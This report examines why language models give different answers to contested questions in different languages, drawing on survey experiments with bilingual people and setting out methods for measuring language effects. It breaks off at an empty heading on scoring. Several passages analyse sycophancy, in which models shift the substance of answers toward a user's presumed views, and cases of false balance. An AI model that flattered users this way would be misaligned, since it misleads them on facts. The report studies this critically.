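# Why language models answer contested questions differently in different languages

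## The same question in two languages, and what could make the answers differ

A large language model is a program that has learned to write by predicting very large amounts of text, and most widely used models can answer in many languages. The language of the user's question, called the query language, can change what the answer claims as well as how it reads. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the balance of three models' answers about the war in Ukraine shifted with the query language. However, *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found only marginal differences between English, Russian, French and Chinese prompts.

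In February 2025, South Korea's National Intelligence Service reported that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek called kimchi a Korean dish when asked in Korean and a Chinese dish when asked the same question in Chinese. Reuters corroborated both answers in a story that The Edge Malaysia ran as *South Korean spy agency says DeepSeek 'excessively' collects personal data* (2025). According to Asia Business Daily's *Kimchi Origin*, the service also found that DeepSeek's English answer said only that kimchi was "related to Korea". DeepSeek described Dano, a festival that both countries celebrate, as Korean when asked in Korean but as Chinese when asked in Chinese or English. The service said that ChatGPT and the Korean chatbot CloverX gave the same answers regardless of language.

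An intelligence service is hardly a neutral examiner of a foreign product, and neither news account gives the number of times each question was asked. That number matters because a model's answers are partly random, so they vary somewhat when someone repeats a question in the same language or rewords it slightly. This is chance variation. Translation errors can also make answers differ. Here, "language effect" means the part of a difference that remains after accounting for chance variation and translation errors. The kimchi report alone does not establish a language effect.

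### Kinds of question, kinds of difference

A contested fact is a factual question to which states or political groups publicly give opposing answers, whether or not the evidence settles it. The definition is deliberately broad and covers questions that have little in common except that they are disputed.

Some contested questions concern a well-documented event that one side denies. Russian forces killed civilians in Bucha, outside Kyiv, in 2022, but the Kremlin claims the massacre was staged. A model that gives the correct answer in English and a different one in Russian is wrong in Russian. Other questions concern a disputed quantity. The Chinese government put the number of deaths in the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown at a few hundred, while some outside estimates run into the thousands, so an honest answer is a range with the source of each figure.

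In disputes over status or attribution, the parties may agree on most of the events but disagree on the standard for settling the question. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) describes Russian media as stressing who controls Crimea and Ukrainian media as stressing whose it is under internationally recognised law. The question of whether Alexander Popov or Guglielmo Marconi invented the radio is of the same type. So is the origin of kimchi, since "origin" could mean the recipe, the pickling technique or the country that made the dish a national emblem. Value judgements, by contrast, have no underlying fact. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked models for advice on dilemmas such as an arranged marriage or a career that parents oppose. Giving different people different advice on these dilemmas is not obviously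 an error, so value questions are a useful comparison for factual ones.

Answers in two languages can contradict each other, as DeepSeek's two statements about kimchi do. More often, probably, both answers are true but differ in what they mention. For *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about disputed inventions in twelve languages. Marconi appeared nearly everywhere, but Popov came up far more often when the question was in Russian. The researchers distinguish this kind of selection from what they call erasure, where an answer presents one claimant as settled fact and names no rival, and they found that erasure was rare. A reader with only one language couldn't notice the selection, because nothing in either answer is false.

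Answers can also differ in tone, with refusal as the extreme case. Li and colleagues quote a Russian state outlet writing that Crimea "rejoined Russia" and a Ukrainian one writing that Russia "annexed" it; the two verbs describe the same event but judge it differently. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, swapped the countries in otherwise identical conflict scenarios and found that models treated them unevenly, mostly in how they framed events and assigned responsibility. For some models, much of the unevenness came from refusing the task, or rejecting its premise, for only one of the two countries. The study varied countries, not languages, but a comparison across languages has to check for the same differences. A neutral tone can also mislead. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Russia's war in Ukraine*, reports that an audit of chatbots by the Policy Genome project faulted some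 Western models for "false balance", meaning even-handed phrasing that lent credibility to a Russian narrative the evidence does not support.

### Where an answer comes from

Differences can arise at three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and what it learns about a subject depends on who wrote about it in each language. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took Llama 2 13b, a model with downloadable weights and little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining on Chinese news articles that the government had scripted. The original model answered yes to the Chinese question "Is China an autocracy?" After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democratic country.

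Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, typically using example conversations and ratings of its answers. At this stage, the developer also trains the model to follow its rules, including which subjects to decline. The model may also learn to please people, since those who rate answers may prefer the ones they agree with.

The last possible cause is web retrieval. Many chatbots now search for pages and read them before replying, so an answer can change even when the model hasn't. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media before asking who owned a disputed territory, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The shift was strongest with articles in English, which governments write for foreigners. Ordinary chatbots can also retrieve such material. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports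 that researchers found chatbots citing Russian outlets under European sanctions.

### Three explanations

The corpus explanation is that answers differ because the texts the model learned from, or retrieves, differ by language. Waight and colleagues focus on state-coordinated media, their term for news text that a government has scripted or curated, wherever it appears. But texts can also differ without government involvement. Russian speakers write about Popov because Russia celebrates him, and a model trained on their writing tends to produce his name in Russian sentences. Under this explanation, the model doesn't need to represent the person asking.

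The second explanation is that the model infers its audience, guessing from cues such as language who the user is and where they live. Models can make similar guesses from other cues. The experiment in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it about unrelated subjects, and its answers followed the politics that the statements implied. The experiment doesn't show whether language alone prompts such a guess.

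Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, asked models for "your country's" international dialling code in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English, a case where different answers would be harmless. Across their 70 questions of this kind, answers generally matched the country of the query language more often than the country of the model's main training language. Someone who asks in Korean very likely wants +82, so language is a sensible cue. But Korean text about "our country" is mostly about Korea, so a model could also produce +82 from patterns in its training text, without inferring anything about the user. Survey researchers face a similar puzzle with bilingual respondents, whose answers can change with the language of the interview.

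Sycophancy means changing the substance of an answer towards what the model takes the user to believe or want. For the query language to cause it, the model has to infer something about the user from the language, infer the user's opinions from that, and change the answer to fit them. An inferred audience is therefore necessary for language-driven sycophancy but not sufficient, because the model may use the inference only to choose relevant detail, as when it adds Popov to an answer about Marconi for a reader of Russian. Guey and colleagues say that local relevance of this kind is not in itself a harm. Falsely telling the same reader that the Bucha massacre was a hoax would be harmful.

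A model's guess about a user's values from their language can also be poor. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, ask whether speaking a language implies anything about a person's identity and values, and leave the question open. Many Ukrainians speak Russian, and Spanish and Arabic are each spoken in many countries whose people agree on little. The researchers also put 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey, to four models. Switching GPT-5.4 from English to other languages shifted its answers by an average of 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1, but brought them no closer to the answers of people interviewed in the matching language (the change was −0.005, very slightly further away). Sycophancy would move answers towards the user's presumed views, so a shift that doesn't go in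 that direction is poor evidence of it.

The literature does not always distinguish these ideas. Jeripity Venkata varied the language and the user's stated country separately, found that GPT-5.4's advice followed the country regardless of the language, and called this "sycophancy to stated identity". That label seems premature, because a user who writes "I am from India" has disclosed a country, not an opinion about arranged marriage. Advice that takes the country into account may be flattering the user or may just be fitting the circumstances. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) draws the distinction more carefully, using invented user biographies that separate a stated political ideology from attributes such as age, race and education, which are at most statistically associated with an ideology.

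### Three duller possibilities

The answers may differ because translation changed the question. The usual Chinese word for kimchi, *paocai*, also names Chinese pickled vegetables unrelated to Korea, and Asia Business Daily's account does not give the Chinese wording that the intelligence service used. If the word was *paocai*, "China" may be a correct answer about a different food. The service's other examples may have the same problem. Dano shares its date and its Chinese characters with the festival that English speakers know as the Dragon Boat Festival. The service also asked about the Northeast Project, a Chinese research programme whose claims about ancient kingdoms angered Koreans. The answers in Chinese and English described an effort to revitalise the north-eastern region, which sounds much more like a separate economic policy.

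The model may also be worse in some languages. It makes more mistakes when it has less text to learn from, and some of those mistakes will look political. In small languages, this explanation is hard to separate from the corpus explanation, because text is scarce and governments write a good deal of it. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in a large multilingual training corpus, compared with 0.2 per cent of the Chinese pages.

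Finally, the developer may have restricted what the system can answer. When asked about the Tiananmen crackdown, DeepSeek's app suggested talking about something else. Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, is a clearer case. In the Policy Genome audit that Nilsson-Julien describes, Alice began to answer an English question about Bucha correctly, then replaced the answer with a statement that it could not respond. The system could evidently produce the correct account, so a lack of good text cannot explain the refusal.

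### What each explanation predicts

An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by changing one thing and keeping everything else the same. The table shows the result to expect if each were the only cause.

| Explanation | Change only the query language | Change only the user's stated country | Change only the user's stated opinion | Change only the training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Answer follows the account common in that language's text | Little change | Little change | Answer follows the new text, most strongly in that text's language |
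| Inferred audience, used only for relevance | Examples and detail change; substance holds | Same kind of change, in any language | Little change | Little change, unless the text alters which country a language suggests |
| Sycophancy | Substance moves towards the presumed views of that language's speakers | Substance moves towards the presumed views of that country | Substance moves towards the opinion, in any language | Little change from new pretraining text; more from new ratings of answers in post-training |
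| Faulty translation | Difference disappears once the wording matches | No change | No change | No systematic change |
| Weaker ability | More errors, on uncontested questions too, with no steady political direction | No change | No change | Improves with more good text in the weak language |
| Developer's restrictions | Refusals or stock phrases wherever a rule covers that language | No change, unless the rule depends on location | No change | No change until the developer alters the rule |

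The corpus row is the least certain. When a prompt mentions Russia, the model may draw on Russian accounts of a subject because the word "Russia" occurs near them in the training text, which would look like a reaction to the user. Several causes can also act at once.

In the kimchi case only the language changed, so only the first column applies, and several rows could explain the different answers. Korean and Chinese internet users have quarrelled over the dish, so the model could have learned opposite claims from text in each language. Or it could have guessed the user's nationality and given the answer that user would like to hear. An ambiguous Chinese word could also explain the difference. A rule that DeepSeek applies to Chinese-language answers is possible too, although the restrictions reported elsewhere produced evasive answers rather than rival claims. Weaker ability is an unlikely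 explanation, since Chinese is presumably among DeepSeek's strongest languages.

ChatGPT's and CloverX's consistent answers across languages don't rule out an influence from their training text. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could remove the difference between languages, for instance by translating every question behind the scenes, without reducing the influence of state media. For DeepSeek, a useful next step would have been to ask in Korean while claiming to live in Beijing, and to ask in Chinese while describing the dish instead of naming it.

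## How bilingual people answer surveys in each of their languages

When pollsters interview some people in English and others in Spanish, the two groups often answer differently, and researchers have to work out whether the cause is the people or the language. Lee (2001), in *Language-of-Interview Effects and Latino Mass Opinion*, compared English and Spanish interviews from a 1989–1990 survey of Latinos in the United States and found differences, some of them large. Lee considered whether the two groups contained different kinds of people, whether the questions measured opinion badly, and whether respondents gave the answers they thought were acceptable. None of these fully explained the differences.

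It is hard to tell from these data whether the interview language itself changes people's answers, because respondents usually choose the language themselves. People who choose Spanish, for example, are more likely to have immigrated recently, and recent immigrants may hold different opinions in any language. Researchers can adjust for traits the survey recorded, such as age or schooling, but not for those it did not record.

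Random assignment removes this problem. The researcher recruits only people who speak both languages and randomly assigns each one a questionnaire in one of the two. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in every other respect, including those nobody measured. A difference in answers too large to be chance must then come from the language of the questionnaire. This comparison alone doesn't show why the language mattered, because a Spanish questionnaire differs from an English one in its wording, in the memories it brings to mind and in what it suggests about whoever sent it, and all of these change together.

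### Experiments on attitudes

*Politics, Language and Thought* (Laitin, 1977) draws on one of the earliest such experiments, which Laitin ran in 1972 in Somali-speaking schools in north-eastern Kenya. The Language Log post *Non-Whorfian linguistic determinism* describes the design. Sixty-four secondary-school students did an interview in one language and a role-playing exercise in the other. A larger group of primary and secondary students completed sentences in either English or Somali. In English, 68 per cent said they preferred home to school, compared with 25 per cent in Somali. Asked for their favourite radio station, 54 per cent named Voice of Kenya in English and 24 per cent in Somali, while 4 per cent named the BBC in English and 24 per cent in Somali.

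These differences are very large for survey research, probably too large to take at face value. The Somali word that Laitin used for "home", *reer*, has strong overtones of clan, and the government of neighbouring Somalia had banned it in a campaign against tribalism. The word for "school", *dugsi*, once meant mainly a Qur'anic school. So the Somali version may have offered a different choice. The radio result is harder to explain by wording, since a station is the same station in both languages. But the primary-school pupils sat three to a desk and shared answers, and Laitin admitted that he may have counted one opinion three times, which would make a chance difference look more reliable than it is.

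Later experiments have found effects of very different sizes. In a review cited by Language Log, the psychologists Daphna Oyserman and Spike Lee looked at attempts to make people think in more individualist or more collectivist ways, some of which changed only the language. The effects of language ranged from −0.42 to 1.70 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), so at least one was in the opposite direction to the one expected.

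Pérez and Tavits (2019), in *Language influences public attitudes toward gender equality*, randomly assigned 1,200 Estonian-Russian bilinguals to an interview in one language or the other. Russian has grammatical gender and Estonian does not, and people expressed more liberal views on gender equality in Estonian, as the researchers had predicted. A second experiment reproduced the result and found no such effect on attitudes with no obvious connection to gender. The researchers credit grammar, but it is difficult to be sure from only one pair of languages. Estonian and Russian speakers also have different media and history, and a bilingual switches between those associations along with the grammar. A comparison of surveys across many countries supported the grammatical account, although those respondents were not randomly assigned a language.

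Other researchers have found almost no shift. In *Exploring Language Effects in Crosscultural Survey Research*, Zavala-Rojas (2018) asked 255 bilingual members of a Dutch panel of immigrants and their children the same political questions twice, first in Dutch and then, after an unrelated questionnaire, in Arabic, English, German, Papiamento or Turkish. They rated their trust in institutions, their satisfaction with politics and the need for change on scales from 0 to 10. Average answers hardly changed. Satisfaction, for instance, averaged 3.61 in Dutch and 3.87 in the other language. One statistical test showed a difference in the questions on satisfaction and change, but it was well below the 0.55 points that Zavala-Rojas had set as the smallest difference worth attention.

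Individuals' answers were less consistent across languages than the averages were. The correlation between a person's underlying attitude in Dutch and in the other language ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Zavala-Rojas infers that respondents had somewhat different associations in each language. That may be right, but no comparison group answered twice in Dutch, so the study can't show how far the correlation would have fallen without a change of language. The study also pooled five languages, so an upward shift in Turkish could have cancelled a downward shift in German.

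### Experiments on facts

Those results all concern attitudes or preferences, which have no correct answer. The best evidence on factual knowledge comes from Kenya, where English and Swahili are both official languages, schools teach both, and neither is tied to a single ethnic group. Rhee and Yang (2023), in *How Language Shapes Public Opinion*, randomly assigned 1,549 Kenyans to take an online survey in English or Swahili. The survey included factual questions, such as the name of the interior minister and the length of a presidential term. On these, the English group scored 0.31 standard deviations higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.41). If scores follow a bell curve, the average respondent in the English group scored higher than about 62 per cent of the Swahili group.

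The English group also reported voting more often, by 0.16 standard deviations, and joining demonstrations less often, by 0.15. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups had presumably voted and demonstrated at similar rates, so the survey language must have changed what people remembered or were willing to report.

One weakness in the design is that Rhee and Yang dropped anyone who did not finish the survey or failed a simple knowledge check. If the people dropped from the Swahili version differed from those dropped from the English version, the remaining groups were no longer quite comparable.

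Two survey experiments with English-Spanish bilingual Latinos in the United States support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Those who answered in English were less likely to refuse questions about American politics, such as the length of a senator's term, and tended to answer them faster. Their lower refusal rate doesn't show that they knew more, and few of the differences in speed were statistically reliable. Answering in English strengthened people's expressed attachment to an American identity but made no difference to their party loyalty, which most people form early and rarely change.

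Pérez and Tavits (2018), in *Language Heightens the Political Salience of Ethnic Divisions*, ran two experiments with bilinguals in Estonia. Those who answered in Russian, the minority language, ranked ethnic relations as a more important issue. They were also more likely to identify correctly which party was hostile to the minority, which is closer to a fact than an attitude. Russian has less political standing than Estonian, yet using it improved knowledge of a party that the minority has reason to watch, whereas in Kenya the language of government improved knowledge of government.

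Almost all of these facts are undisputed, such as who Kenya's interior minister is. The experiments show that language can change whether a person gives the right answer, but not that a bilingual person will endorse one government's account of a war in one language and its enemy's account in the other.

### Measurement equivalence and item bias

The simplest explanation for all these results is that the two language versions of the questionnaire measured different things. A question has measurement equivalence if two people with the same underlying knowledge or attitude have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever language they use. A question that fails this condition has item bias.

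For a question with a right answer, statisticians often write the chance of a correct response as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's knowledge, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the chance of success rises with knowledge. Item bias means that a or b differs between languages. Suppose that a is 1 in both languages, but that b is 0 in English and 0.5 in Spanish. Somebody with θ = 0 then has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly in English and a 38 per cent chance in Spanish. Raw scores would make this person look less informed in Spanish, although θ has not changed.

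Across four studies, political scientists randomly assigned 3,026 bilingual Latinos to answer standard political questions in English or Spanish and fitted models of this type. They found item bias in questions about identity, attitudes and political knowledge. To check whether bad translation was the cause, they collected ratings of the translations, but questions with worse-rated translations were not more biased. Questions with hardly any text to mistranslate also showed bias.

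This makes item bias an ambiguous explanation. Separating a question's difficulty from the knowledge of the people answering it requires an assumption, and after random assignment the natural one is that both groups have the same distribution of θ. If English makes the names of American politicians easier to remember, then under that assumption a question about them will appear easier in English, just as it would if the translator had made a mistake. A finding of item bias therefore shows that scores in the two languages are not comparable, but it doesn't show why, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not distinguish the psychological mechanisms that might explain it.

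In some cases, the wording of the question does seem to explain the difference. In a critique of Pérez and Tavits's book *Voicing Politics*, Anderson (2025) accepts that their Estonian respondents answered differently in Russian, but argues that every Russian translation of "nationalist" also suggests "anti-Russian". A question in Russian about the most nationalist party would therefore contain a hint that the Estonian version lacks. This is a good objection, and researchers could test it fairly easily by asking in both languages which party is most hostile to Russian speakers. If the gap between the two languages disappears, the word "nationalist" was responsible for it.

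Anderson's conclusion that no practical questionnaire can control the unspoken context people bring to a question seems too strong, and it would invalidate most survey research. In the Dutch panel, Zavala-Rojas checked equivalence in three steps: whether the same questions belonged together in both languages, whether each was equally closely tied to the underlying attitude, and whether people with the same attitude gave the same average answer. The questions passed all three. The sample was 255 people spread over five languages, so the study could easily have missed a problem in one of them, but the result suggests that at least approximate equivalence is sometimes possible.

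### Easier recall

People remember things better in circumstances similar to those in which they learned them. Scuba divers who learn a list of words underwater, for example, recall it better underwater. Fernandez-Duque, Standley and colleagues (2025) review the evidence that language has a similar effect on memory in *Language-Dependent Memory in Bilingualism*. One of them, who grew up in Moldova, can easily give a childhood telephone number in Romanian but struggles to do so in English.

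The experiment closest to this report's subject tested the general knowledge of twenty native Mandarin speakers who had lived in an English-speaking country for an average of about five and a half years. Some questions had two acceptable answers, one that participants had probably learned in Mandarin and one that they had probably learned in English. For example, when asked where and when Japan launched its initial attack in the Second World War, a participant could say Pearl Harbor in 1941 or Lugouqiao, the Marco Polo Bridge near Beijing, in 1937. On such questions, participants gave the answer learned in Mandarin 72 per cent of the time when asked in Mandarin and 49 per cent of the time when asked in English. The rest of the time, they gave the answer learned in English.

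When a question had only one right answer, the language had no reliable effect on accuracy, although there were signs that people answered more slowly in the "wrong" language. So language mostly influenced which of several known answers people thought of first. The Japanese example is the closest these experiments come to a contested fact, because the choice of date implies a view of when the war began and who its first victims were.

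In that experiment, the researchers had to infer where participants had learned each fact. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues describe an experiment that avoided this problem by teaching English-Spanish bilinguals material from biology, chemistry, history and mythology in one language, then testing them in the same language or the other. Participants gave more correct answers when the languages matched, but only if they were about equally proficient in both. For people who were much weaker in one language, the effort of using it may have outweighed any other effect. Group loyalty and politeness give people little reason to answer chemistry questions less accurately when the language changes, so recall is the natural explanation.

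Recall is also the best explanation of the Kenyan result. Kenya's laws and most of its leading newspapers are in English, and politicians speaking Swahili switch to English to discuss land titles. Wanting to impress somebody also doesn't help a person name the interior minister. This is a simpler and stronger argument than the one Rhee and Yang offer, that the advantage of English appeared only among respondents with high English proficiency. They divided the English group by proficiency in English and the Swahili group by proficiency in Swahili, so they were comparing fluent English speakers, who probably had more schooling, with people whose English might have been good or bad. Random assignment doesn't make those groups comparable.

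### Group identity

A language can also remind people that they belong to a group, so that the group's values or grievances influence their answers more. Zhang (2018), in *Political Implications of Bilingual Cognition*, discusses a related idea from psychology called cultural frame switching, in which bilinguals draw on different networks of cultural knowledge depending on the situation. Zhang adds that researchers might then have to record a bilingual's opinion separately for each language instead of treating it as a single quantity.

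If identity is the mechanism, the effect should appear mainly among people who identify with the group. Clist and Verschoor (2017) tested this in eastern Uganda with a public goods game, in which players decide how much money to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. Players who heard the instructions in Luganda gave 30 per cent more than those who heard them in the language of the local Gisu people. The language made a difference only for the players most closely associated with Gisu culture, whereas a mistranslation should have affected the others too. The game also didn't require players to recall any facts, and they were giving away real money, not just describing themselves to an interviewer.

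Identity can't fully explain these effects, however. In Kenya, English had almost no effect on whether respondents identified more with the nation or with their ethnic group (0.03 standard deviations, well within chance), but it still changed how many factual questions they got right. Pérez and Tavits's Estonian finding is more ambiguous because any of three effects could have produced it. Russian may have made people feel more like members of a minority, it may have reminded them of political news they had first heard in Russian, or the translated word may have revealed the answer.

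### Accommodation to the listener

The fourth mechanism is accommodation, in which people adjust an answer to suit whoever seems to be asking. The psychologists Michael Bond and Kuo-Shu Yang studied it in the early 1980s with Chinese-English bilinguals in Hong Kong, whose approval of cultural values changed with the language of the questionnaire. The title of their 1982 paper contrasts accommodation with "ethnic affirmation", in which respondents assert their own group's values more strongly because the language is foreign. Both reactions are plausible, but a theory that allows for both can explain a shift in either direction, so it is hard to test by direction alone.

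In the American experiments, Latinos expressed their Latino identity more strongly in English than in Spanish. The researcher took this as evidence against the desire to please, since people adapting to an English-speaking audience would be expected to play that identity down. The same result would also be predicted by ethnic affirmation, the idea that people assert their ethnic identity more strongly when using another group's language.

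A better approach is to measure responses that are hard to adjust on purpose. Harvard (2010), a news report, described one such test of bilinguals' attitudes to ethnic groups. Participants pressed one key for a Moroccan name or a good word and another for a French name or a bad word, and then the pairings switched. Someone who responds faster when "Moroccan" and "good" share a key presumably associates the two. Bilinguals' associations changed with the language of the test, and the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji said that the results challenged the view that attitudes are stable. Participants respond in a fraction of a second, so deliberate accommodation seems unlikely here, although identity and old associations remain possible explanations.

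Some of the Kenyan answers do look like accommodation. In English, respondents were less likely to agree that a leader's main duty is to help the leader's home community, or to describe their own ethnic group as badly off or unfairly treated. Rhee and Yang attribute this to social desirability, reasoning that English suggests a survey from the government or some other official body. Because the survey was online, respondents would have been accommodating a listener they imagined from the language. Fear seems to have played little part. Self-reported anxiety and similar feelings accounted for about 0.003 of the 0.31 standard deviation difference in knowledge, and for similarly little of most other effects.

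### What carries over to language models

Each mechanism has a possible counterpart in a model, though some of the matches are closer than others.

| Mechanism | In a bilingual person | Nearest counterpart in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Item bias | The two versions ask different things, or one is harder | Faulty translation, or a term with different political overtones in each language |
| Easier recall | What the person learned in that language comes to mind first | Corpus explanation: claims common in that language's text become more probable |
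| Group identity | The language reminds the person of a group they belong to | The model writes as a typical author in that language would, "our country" included |
| Accommodation | The person adapts to whoever seems to be asking | Inferred audience, and sycophancy if the substance changes to please |

Item bias affects language models in almost the same way as it affects bilingual people, because the ambiguity is in the question. The Latino studies show that even well-translated questions can work differently in different languages, so checking only the quality of a prompt's translation can miss this bias.

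The recall experiments suggest looking for evidence of the corpus explanation in questions with several acceptable answers, where language affected the Mandarin speakers most. Models show something similar when they answer in Russian and add Popov to the history of radio. The experiment that controlled which language people learned in closely resembles one by Waight and colleagues, who added Chinese state-scripted news to a model's training. In both cases the researchers changed what the subject learned instead of guessing at it afterwards.

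Group identity is the explanation that fits language models least closely, because a model belongs to no ethnic group. But models are trained on a great deal of text by people who do, and a Russian prompt may lead a model to continue in the voice of a Russian author. This differs from adapting the answer to an inferred Russian reader, although both could produce the same sentence about Crimea. Continuing in an author's voice is probably best treated as a form of the corpus explanation, since it requires no inference about the user.

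Bilingual people and language models get their knowledge from different kinds of sources. A bilingual person learns in both languages over a single life. The Mandarin speaker who says "Pearl Harbor" in English also knows about the Marco Polo Bridge, and could notice that the two answers conflict and reconcile them. What a model learned in Russian and what it learned in Ukrainian came mostly from different authors, many of whom never read each other and some of whom were writing propaganda, so their claims may never have been reconciled. Switching languages therefore mostly changes which part of their own knowledge a person recalls, but it could lead a model to repeat a different author's claim. For this reason, the human experiments may understate how much a model's factual answers can differ between languages. However, the differences might also be smaller than in people, because a model's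 languages share much of its internal processing and developers can train it to be consistent.

Bilingual respondents also have something at stake in the interview. They may fear a government that could be behind the survey, or want the interviewer to think well of them, and they will remember the conversation afterwards. A model faces no such consequences. Post-training is the closest it has to a social stake, and could produce behaviour that resembles accommodation without any similar motive. A developer's rule that blocks a subject in one language also has little human parallel, except perhaps in the instructions given to a press officer.

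Models are much easier to study than people in one respect, because an experimenter can ask a model a question in Dutch and then ask it in Turkish in a fresh conversation, with no memory of the first. Zavala-Rojas could not make her respondents forget the Dutch questions. The experimenter can also repeat each version a hundred times to measure chance variation. But all those runs come from one model, whereas the 1,549 Kenyans were different people. Treating a thousand runs as a thousand independent subjects would repeat Laitin's mistake with the shared desks.

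## Asking the same question in every language and measuring the difference

To measure a language effect, a researcher needs to know how much a model's answers differ between languages and how much they vary by chance within each one. Measuring both takes six steps: choosing questions and controls, translating them, rewording them, asking them repeatedly, scoring the answers, and counting refusals. A mistake in any step can look like a language effect or hide a real one.

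### Choosing questions and controls

The researcher also needs control questions whose answers should be the same in every language. Questions about undisputed facts, such as the year two countries signed a treaty, work well if they have the same format as the contested questions. If these answers also change with the language, the likely causes are poor translation or a model that is weaker in one language, and either would affect the answers to the contested questions too.

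Some undisputed facts make poor controls. Kim and Kim's questions about "your country" invite a different answer in each language, so they can't serve as a baseline for the study's questions about disputed islands.

Testing a third language as a control also helps. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked eleven models about disputes between the United States and China and scored the answers from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States). Switching from English to Mandarin moved the average score by −0.84, while switching to Portuguese moved it by only −0.12. Portuguese speakers have no particular side in these disputes, so the smaller shift is a rough estimate of the effect of simply leaving English, which leaves most of the Mandarin shift unexplained.

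The same study also gave the models the reverse of every statement, because models tend to agree with whatever they read. One statement was that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and its reverse swapped "preserve" and "undermine". A model that agrees with both has no position on Taiwan. Mistral Small agreed more readily than any other model, by 1.22 on a scale from −2 to +2, but its position was practically neutral, at 0.045, when the researchers combined the two directions. If a model agrees more readily in one language than in another, a questionnaire that uses only one direction will make this look like a difference in position.

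### Translating, and names that take a side

At least two people should translate each question independently. If a model's answers differ as much between two Spanish versions as between Spanish and English, the translation probably caused the difference between languages.

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French. This questionnaire uses 62 statements to place a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They then repeated the test with machine translations from DeepL in place of the official Spanish and French versions. DeepL worded 55 of the 62 Spanish items differently. Thirteen differences between languages had been robust, meaning that they did not depend on a handful of items,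 and twelve of them remained robust in the same direction. But on the economic axis, Qwen-2.5 went from slightly further left in Spanish than in French (−0.31) to clearly further right (+1.06).

A common check is to translate the question back into the original language and see whether the meaning survives. This catches plain mistakes but can miss a word that is ambiguous only in the target language. For example, a translator who sees *paocai* in a question about Korea may well turn it back into "kimchi", which hides the ambiguity. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), a paper on how chatbots handle election questions, describes translations that keep the number and order of words as close to the original as possible. This makes the prompts easier to compare but can produce sentences that no native speaker would type.

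Another fault is leaving part of the prompt untranslated. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked models in German, French, Italian and Romansh to vote on Swiss referendums, but left the title and date of each vote in German. This may have made the answers more alike across languages.

Some words have no neutral translation. South Korea and Japan both claim a group of islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima, and either name suggests who owns them. Kim and Kim wrote "Dokdo/Takeshima", which is fair to both sides but reveals the dispute to the model. English has a third name, the Liancourt Rocks, though hardly anyone asking in Korean or Japanese would use an equivalent. In Russian, even "in Ukraine" requires a choice. *Na Ukraine* is the usual form in Russia, while many Ukrainians insist on *v Ukraine*, which uses the same preposition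 as most other countries.

It is probably best to ask the question with each name in each language, which makes four prompts for the islets. If the answer changes with the name in both languages, the name has an effect, and if it changes with the language whichever name is used, the language has an effect. Two of the four prompts will be odd, since few people ask in Korean who owns Takeshima. The researcher should therefore also report the natural pairings separately, because they show what ordinary users receive, even though they combine the effects of name and language.

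### Rewording and repeating

Next, the researcher writes several versions of each question within each language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used DeepL to reword the questionnaire by translating it into German and back. In English alone, rewording changed the economic scores of four of the five models by 0.9 to 2.5 points, as much as many of the differences between languages. The researchers collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so wording may not explain all of the change.

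Rewording can change a question too little or too much. Translating the items into German and back left nine English items unchanged but only three French ones, so it probably understated the effect of wording more in English than in French. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that two paraphrases may carry different amounts of information, and that there is no theoretical reason to expect a model to treat them more alike than two translations. A careless paraphrase adds variation within a language and can hide a real difference between languages, so native speakers should check that the versions mean the same thing.

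The form of a question also affects the results. In Guey and colleagues' study of disputed inventions, 11.2 per cent of answers to open questions left out every rival claimant, compared with 3.1 per cent when the question named two claimants. A researcher who asked only "Popov or Marconi?" would miss most such answers in every language.

Each version then needs to be asked repeatedly, each time in a fresh conversation. A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words. At zero, the same prompt produces nearly the same answer each time, so repetition reveals almost nothing about chance variation. Barmettler used zero, which makes the results easy to reproduce but doesn't measure how often a vote would have gone the other way. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* recommends at least two runs. Two may be enough to reveal that an answer is unstable, but not how unstable it is. Guey and colleagues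 used 64 runs in their US–China audit.

Running the same questions more times doesn't make up for having too few of them. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) scored models' stances on 62 political statements and reports an average of −1.10 in English and −0.03 in Spanish. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap a good deal, running from −2.07 to −0.04 in English and from −0.97 to 0.86 in Spanish, which leaves it unclear whether there is a real gap between the languages. Much of the intervals' width probably comes from differences between the statements, which more runs would not reduce. Because the statements were the same in both languages, a better test would subtract the English score from the Spanish one for each statement before averaging.

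### Scoring the answers

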